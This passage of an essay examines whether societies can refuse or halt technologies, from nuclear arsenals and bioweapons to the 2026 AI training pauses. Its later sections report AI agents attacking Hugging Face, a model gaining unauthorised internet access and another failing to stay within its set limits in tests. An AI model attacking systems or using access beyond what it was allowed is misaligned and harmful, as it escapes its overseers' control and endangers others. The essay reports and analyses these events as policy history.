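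Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American, which leaves leaders little time to decide whether to launch. This is perhaps the clearest case of control that governments could regain by giving up a capability, here the ability to launch quickly. China has long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and has still deterred attacks, so the short decision times come more from how governments choose to deploy the weapons than from the weapons themselves. But China may be moving toward higher alert. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has up to 34 warheads with its operational forces, and it is building an early-warning system.

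The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. He offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted a treaty that included China, which refused.

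Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense because it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russian officials replied that Britain and France should then be included too, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports. Each demand is reasonable by itself, but meeting both would require five governments to agree, when agreement between two was already hard. Without inspections or exchanges of data, each government also has to guess more about what the others are building, and overestimates helped drive the original arms race.

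In May 2026 a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, according to *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

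Trump remarked after the meeting that once you have nuclear weapons, "it's very hard to not have them". The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), which quotes him, suggests starting with something easier, an agreement among the United States, Russia and China to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has such an agreement with each of the other two. This modest step could help prevent false alarms like the one in January 1995, when Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile and Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the case he would use to order a launch. Norway had sent a warning weeks before, but it had not reached the operators.

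### People and launch decisions

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China said so together in November 2024. France and Britain have a broader policy of keeping people involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out such a decision. India told the United Nations in October 2026 that people should make the decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

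The UN General Assembly asked for more in December 2025, when it adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control over all the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry messages to them, including those that use AI, and urges governments to publish policies saying how they will ensure this. No country with nuclear weapons voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored how AI could improve nuclear command and communication systems.

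So the nuclear powers that have made promises disagree with the Assembly mainly about the stages before the decision. Governments are secretive about this, but Kristensen and Korda say that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems. They say experts assume that it mostly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and that it has no authority to launch. A government could keep its promise and still give its president six minutes to decide from a machine-written summary. Petrov could reject his computer's report because he knew how the satellites worked, had other instruments to check and could think of a reason why the report made no sense. An officer who gets a single assessment combining all the sensor data may have none of these advantages, even though the decision is formally his.

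## Whether a society can refuse or stop a technology

If technologies controlled the people who create them, societies would rarely refuse one, and their refusals would not last. South Africa scrapped its nuclear bombs, but few South Africans had known about them and hardly anyone's living depended on them. A technology that many people use or want is harder for a society to give up, and how much harder depends partly on when the society tries.

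### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, described this problem of timing as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As with Hughes's momentum, people can easily change a technology only before they know what harm it will do. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the difficulty of changing it later to the groups that by then want it to continue.

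A society can get stuck with a harmful technology without having made a foolish decision. Suppose that banning a new technology would mean losing benefits worth 10, and that there is a 10 per cent chance it will turn out to do 60 worth of harm. The expected harm is 0.1 × 60 = 6, which is less than 10, so the society allows it. Ten years later people discover that it is harmful, but giving it up would now mean a loss of 80, so they put up with the harm of 60.

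Collingridge thought control was still possible. Since people foresee so little, he wanted them to choose technologies that they could correct or abandon cheaply. If the society in the example had kept the later cost of giving up its technology at 20, it would have lost 20 instead of 60 in the bad case. A 10 per cent chance of saving 40 is worth 4, so it could sensibly have spent up to 4 at the beginning to keep that later cost down.

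*Collingridge and Educational Technology* (Croy, 1996) restates Collingridge's dilemma as a formal argument. A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late one, when it is hard to change, so people always face one difficulty or the other. The argument holds only if there are just two stages. There may be a period in between, when the first harms have appeared but not much depends on the technology yet.

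People also sometimes know more at the start than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. In the 1920s American companies began adding lead to petrol to stop engines knocking. By 1925 several workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning and doctors had warned about the exhaust. The manufacturer stopped selling it for about a year. The doctors' opponents wanted proof of danger to the public, and sales resumed in 1926 after a committee of experts found none. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

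### Biologists and biological weapons

In July 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments because they suspected, without proof, that they might be dangerous. They had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that might live in the human gut. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

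Scientists seem to have kept to the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. This was fairly easy, because few laboratories could do the experiments and many of the scientists who stopped had asked for the pause themselves. They also expected to resume the work. The organisers confined the Asilomar meeting to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, which some people might have wanted to refuse for good. As the years passed without an accident, the American authorities relaxed the rules. The biologists got round the first half of Collingridge's dilemma by stopping before they knew what harm the experiments might do, but they stopped for only a few months.

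President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after the United States had spent more than 25 years developing them. His advisers thought them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, extended the ban to every country that joined, but it had no inspectors.

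The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it. Its biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian drug research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

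For nearly two decades, the treaty therefore failed to give governments collective control over these weapons. But the United States kept to its own decision while its main rival cheated, even after the deaths in Sverdlovsk made American officials suspicious. It could do this because it had other ways to deter an attack.

### Airliners, clones and guns

Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, when the Senate voted 51 to 46 against it. The government had already spent about a billion dollars on the project, and thousands of Boeing workers lost their jobs. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and the possible damage to the atmosphere. In 1964 the government had flown supersonic jets over Oklahoma City about eight times a day for six months, and roughly a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the sonic booms. In 1973 regulators banned civil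 supersonic flights over American land.

Britain and France built Concorde anyway. Their national airlines flew it from 1976 to 2003, but no other airline bought one, so the United States lost little by staying out. Its refusal has lasted more than fifty years but may not be final, because in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban on supersonic flights over land.

Human cloning has met wider resistance. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell, after 276 failures. Many governments then banned using the method to make babies. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably possible, but nobody has shown they have done it. The company Clonaid claimed success in 2002 but offered no proof.

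Few people would gain much from human cloning. Couples who can't conceive usually have other treatments, and a doctor who tried cloning would risk many miscarriages and sick children. Gene editing has more obvious uses, and scientists' restraint over it has already failed once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, although most of his colleagues thought it was far too early. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

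Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized the story of Japan's gunmakers, which Dafoe used as an example. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. Perrin argued that the Japanese then deliberately went back to the sword, partly because samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. He hoped that modern countries could give up nuclear weapons in the same way.

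Historians of Japan have raised serious objections. Lords kept their guns and gunners. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes guns as common farm tools that villagers used to protect their crops from boar and deer. Japan also had hardly any wars between 1638 and the 1850s, so its rulers had little reason to pay for better guns. This looks more like a lack of demand than a refusal. It still counts against Ellul, because gunmakers in a skilled and prosperous country did little to improve their guns for two centuries when nobody needed better ones.

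| Case | Who refused | What it cost them | Could others check? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments | The biologists themselves | A few months' work | Fairly easily, with so few laboratories | About seven months |
| Biological weapons | The United States, then most countries | Little, for a country with nuclear weapons | No, the treaty had no inspectors | In the United States, yes; the Soviet Union cheated |
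| Supersonic airliner | The US Congress | About $1 billion already spent, and jobs | Yes | More than 50 years |
| Cloned babies | Many governments and most scientists | Very little | With difficulty | So far, as far as anyone knows |
| Guns in Japan | The shoguns, if anyone did | Little before 1853 | Partly, through licences | Guns never disappeared |

In most of the lasting refusals, people gave up little compared with what they kept. This fits the rivalry view, which predicts that people can refuse a technology when competitors don't gain much by using it. These cases are harder to explain on the view that technology is autonomous, because its defenders have to show why the people who had built or funded a workable airliner and a workable weapon could give them up so easily.

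### Skills that die out

A refusal may become harder to reverse with time if people forget how to make the thing they gave up. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded this after finding that much knowledge about nuclear weapons exists only in the designers' heads. If all the designers retired without training successors, the documents and the physics would survive, but nobody would have the experience to judge whether a new design would work. A later generation would then have to reinvent the bomb, at least in part. Even with a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, Soviet scientists took about four years to test a copy.

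But much of that time went into producing plutonium, so it is weak evidence about design skills. An American experiment in the 1960s also suggests that people could recover the basic skills quickly. The weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design, but not build, a bomb using published sources. Within three years they had a credible design.

Manufacturing skills may be easier to lose. In the 2000s American officials found that their factories could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material used in some warheads. Few records of the process survived, and most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left. Recovering the method took several years, even with government money and help from some former staff. Lost skills could therefore delay a government that wanted to rearm, perhaps long enough for others to notice. But the skills start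 to fade only after people stop working on the weapons, and no government with a large nuclear arsenal has stopped.

### What a list of refusals can prove

Five cases cannot show how often refusal works, because anyone who looks for technologies that people gave up will find the successes and miss most of the failures. The same five successes would turn up whether people had seriously tried to stop ten technologies or a hundred. Some of the successes are also doubtful. Congress refused to fund the supersonic airliner, for example, but the plane might have failed anyway for lack of customers.

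Believers in autonomous technology also choose their cases selectively. Ellul and Winner wrote about electricity, cars and television, which are everywhere because people adopted them. These technologies would look just as irresistible even if people had rejected many other inventions, now mostly forgotten.

The five cases refute the claim that nobody can refuse a technology that works. To find out how rare refusal is, a historian would have to list every technology that, say, a national legislature or a scientific academy seriously considered stopping in a given period, and then find out what happened to each. Even this list would leave out technologies that people adopted without considering refusing them, the ones that worried Winner most.

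### Joy's proposal

In April 2000, Wired published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that his own profession would keep developing dangerous technologies, as most of the atomic scientists had kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat. He was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things from individual molecules). Their products might be able to copy themselves, so a single mistake could spread. A nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large factories, but he thought a few people with the right knowledge could use these newer technologies to kill on an enormous scale.

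Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous research, which he called relinquishment. Scientists would take an oath not to do it, and inspectors would check that companies and governments kept their promises. He cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent, but the Soviet programme that broke the treaty banning them shows how hard his plan would be to enforce. Inspection would work least well for the technologies Joy feared most, those that require only knowledge, because there would be very little to inspect. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields of research would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground, though he accepted narrower bans.

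AI resembles the atomic bomb more than Joy's argument suggested. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that are difficult to hide, so only a few companies can do it, and inspectors could find the sites. But anyone who gets hold of a finished model can copy it like any other file. AI is therefore easier to stop before training than afterwards.

### The pauses of 2026

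In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. None of the leading companies did. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause would have made little sense then because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Amodei says the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument illustrates the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still easy to change.

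Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. A new version of the policy in February 2026 dropped this pledge. Anthropic could still choose to pause, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

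The first pauses came that summer, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its large run resumed.

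Later that month Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, taking up the language of *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of leading AI companies. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models became that capable could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training.

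Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements among companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which makes collective restraint harder even when every company wants it.

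OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September after one of them gained unauthorised access to the internet. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### What governments agreed

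On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies may choose their own auditors and methods of testing. None of the layers requires a company to slow down or stop. The accord is voluntary, and the president called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the document leaves open whether the government will later turn these measures into law.

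The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, for example, the US government would need a way to convince the Chinese government that it had not ordered an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

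Neither the United States nor China agreed to limit what its companies build. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. One obstacle, which von Neumann saw in 1955, is that each government thinks it could lose an advantage by accepting a ban.

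### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from making the models more capable to making them safer, and that more than a hundred others were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay.

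Amodei also introduced an experimental rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let regulators block the training of powerful models that lack adequate safeguards.

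The effect of such a wait depends on how fast models help to build their successors. If each new model takes 120 days to develop, and the work can start only when the previous model is available to help, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12 per cent and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. If AI shortened the work to 30 days, the 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 47 per cent. So the rule slows progress most when AI is speeding up its own development, which is what worries Amodei. It would slow progress less if researchers could get almost as much help from the older model while they waited.

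OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how far AI should surpass people. They also wrote that competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Both are good reasons to expect the limits to be hard to agree on.

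### Can the makers of AI still stop?

The pauses show that the makers of AI can act on a warning. They stopped expensive work, shelved a finished product and moved staff, and Anthropic did some of this before anything had gone wrong. No machine prevented them from pausing, and their competitors did not immediately force them to resume. The pauses also resemble the biologists' moratorium of 1974, because a small number of expert groups could decide to wait. AI may now be between Collingridge's two stages, when the first harms have appeared and people can still change course before doing so becomes too difficult.

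Sceptics can accept all of this and still think the companies are not in control. The known pauses lasted for weeks or left other work running, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter period that Amodei said would make a real difference. Anthropic also paused when it was among the leaders and OpenAI had already slowed down, the conditions under which its own February policy would make a pause easiest. The companies have far more at stake than the biologists did. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, so they could hardly give it up without rebuilding much of how they work.

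Amodei's reasons for continuing AI development do not settle whether it can be stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". If stopping is infeasible, AI's makers have lost control over whether it gets built, but if it is only undesirable, they are choosing to build it. Outsiders cannot tell which is true by watching the makers continue, because they would continue in either case. Companies that share the fatalism Fromm saw in Brzezinski are also unlikely to find out whether they could stop together.

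Amodei hopes that competition can also spread restraint. Anthropic tells its recruits to let other companies know which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the same practices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which gives its rivals a reason to go faster too. Both effects are plausible, and one way to judge which is larger is to see whether rivals copy Anthropic's delays as readily as its products.

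Some people at AI companies may not want humans to keep control. Lotz mentions an Axios colleague's report that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei has rejected the idea and disputed the reporting. If such a view spread, AI development could continue even if competition eased, because the people building AI had decided not to stop.

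People who think the makers are still in control should change their minds if a company's own tests show that a model is unsafe and it goes ahead because a rival is catching up. They should also have doubts if companies shorten their waiting periods whenever they fall behind, or if Congress passes a limit that nobody can enforce. People who think competition now determines what the makers do should reconsider if several leading companies, including at least one in China, hold back for a year or more at a real sacrifice, with outside inspectors checking them, even though any of them could gain by going ahead.

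An earlier test comes in January. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by then, according to UA.News. Extending the delay while a rival releases a stronger model would be good evidence that the company can still stop. Resuming with the security work unfinished would be evidence that it can't, or won't. If the company finishes the work and starts training on time, it will remain unclear whether it can stop until it faces a pause that would hurt it more.
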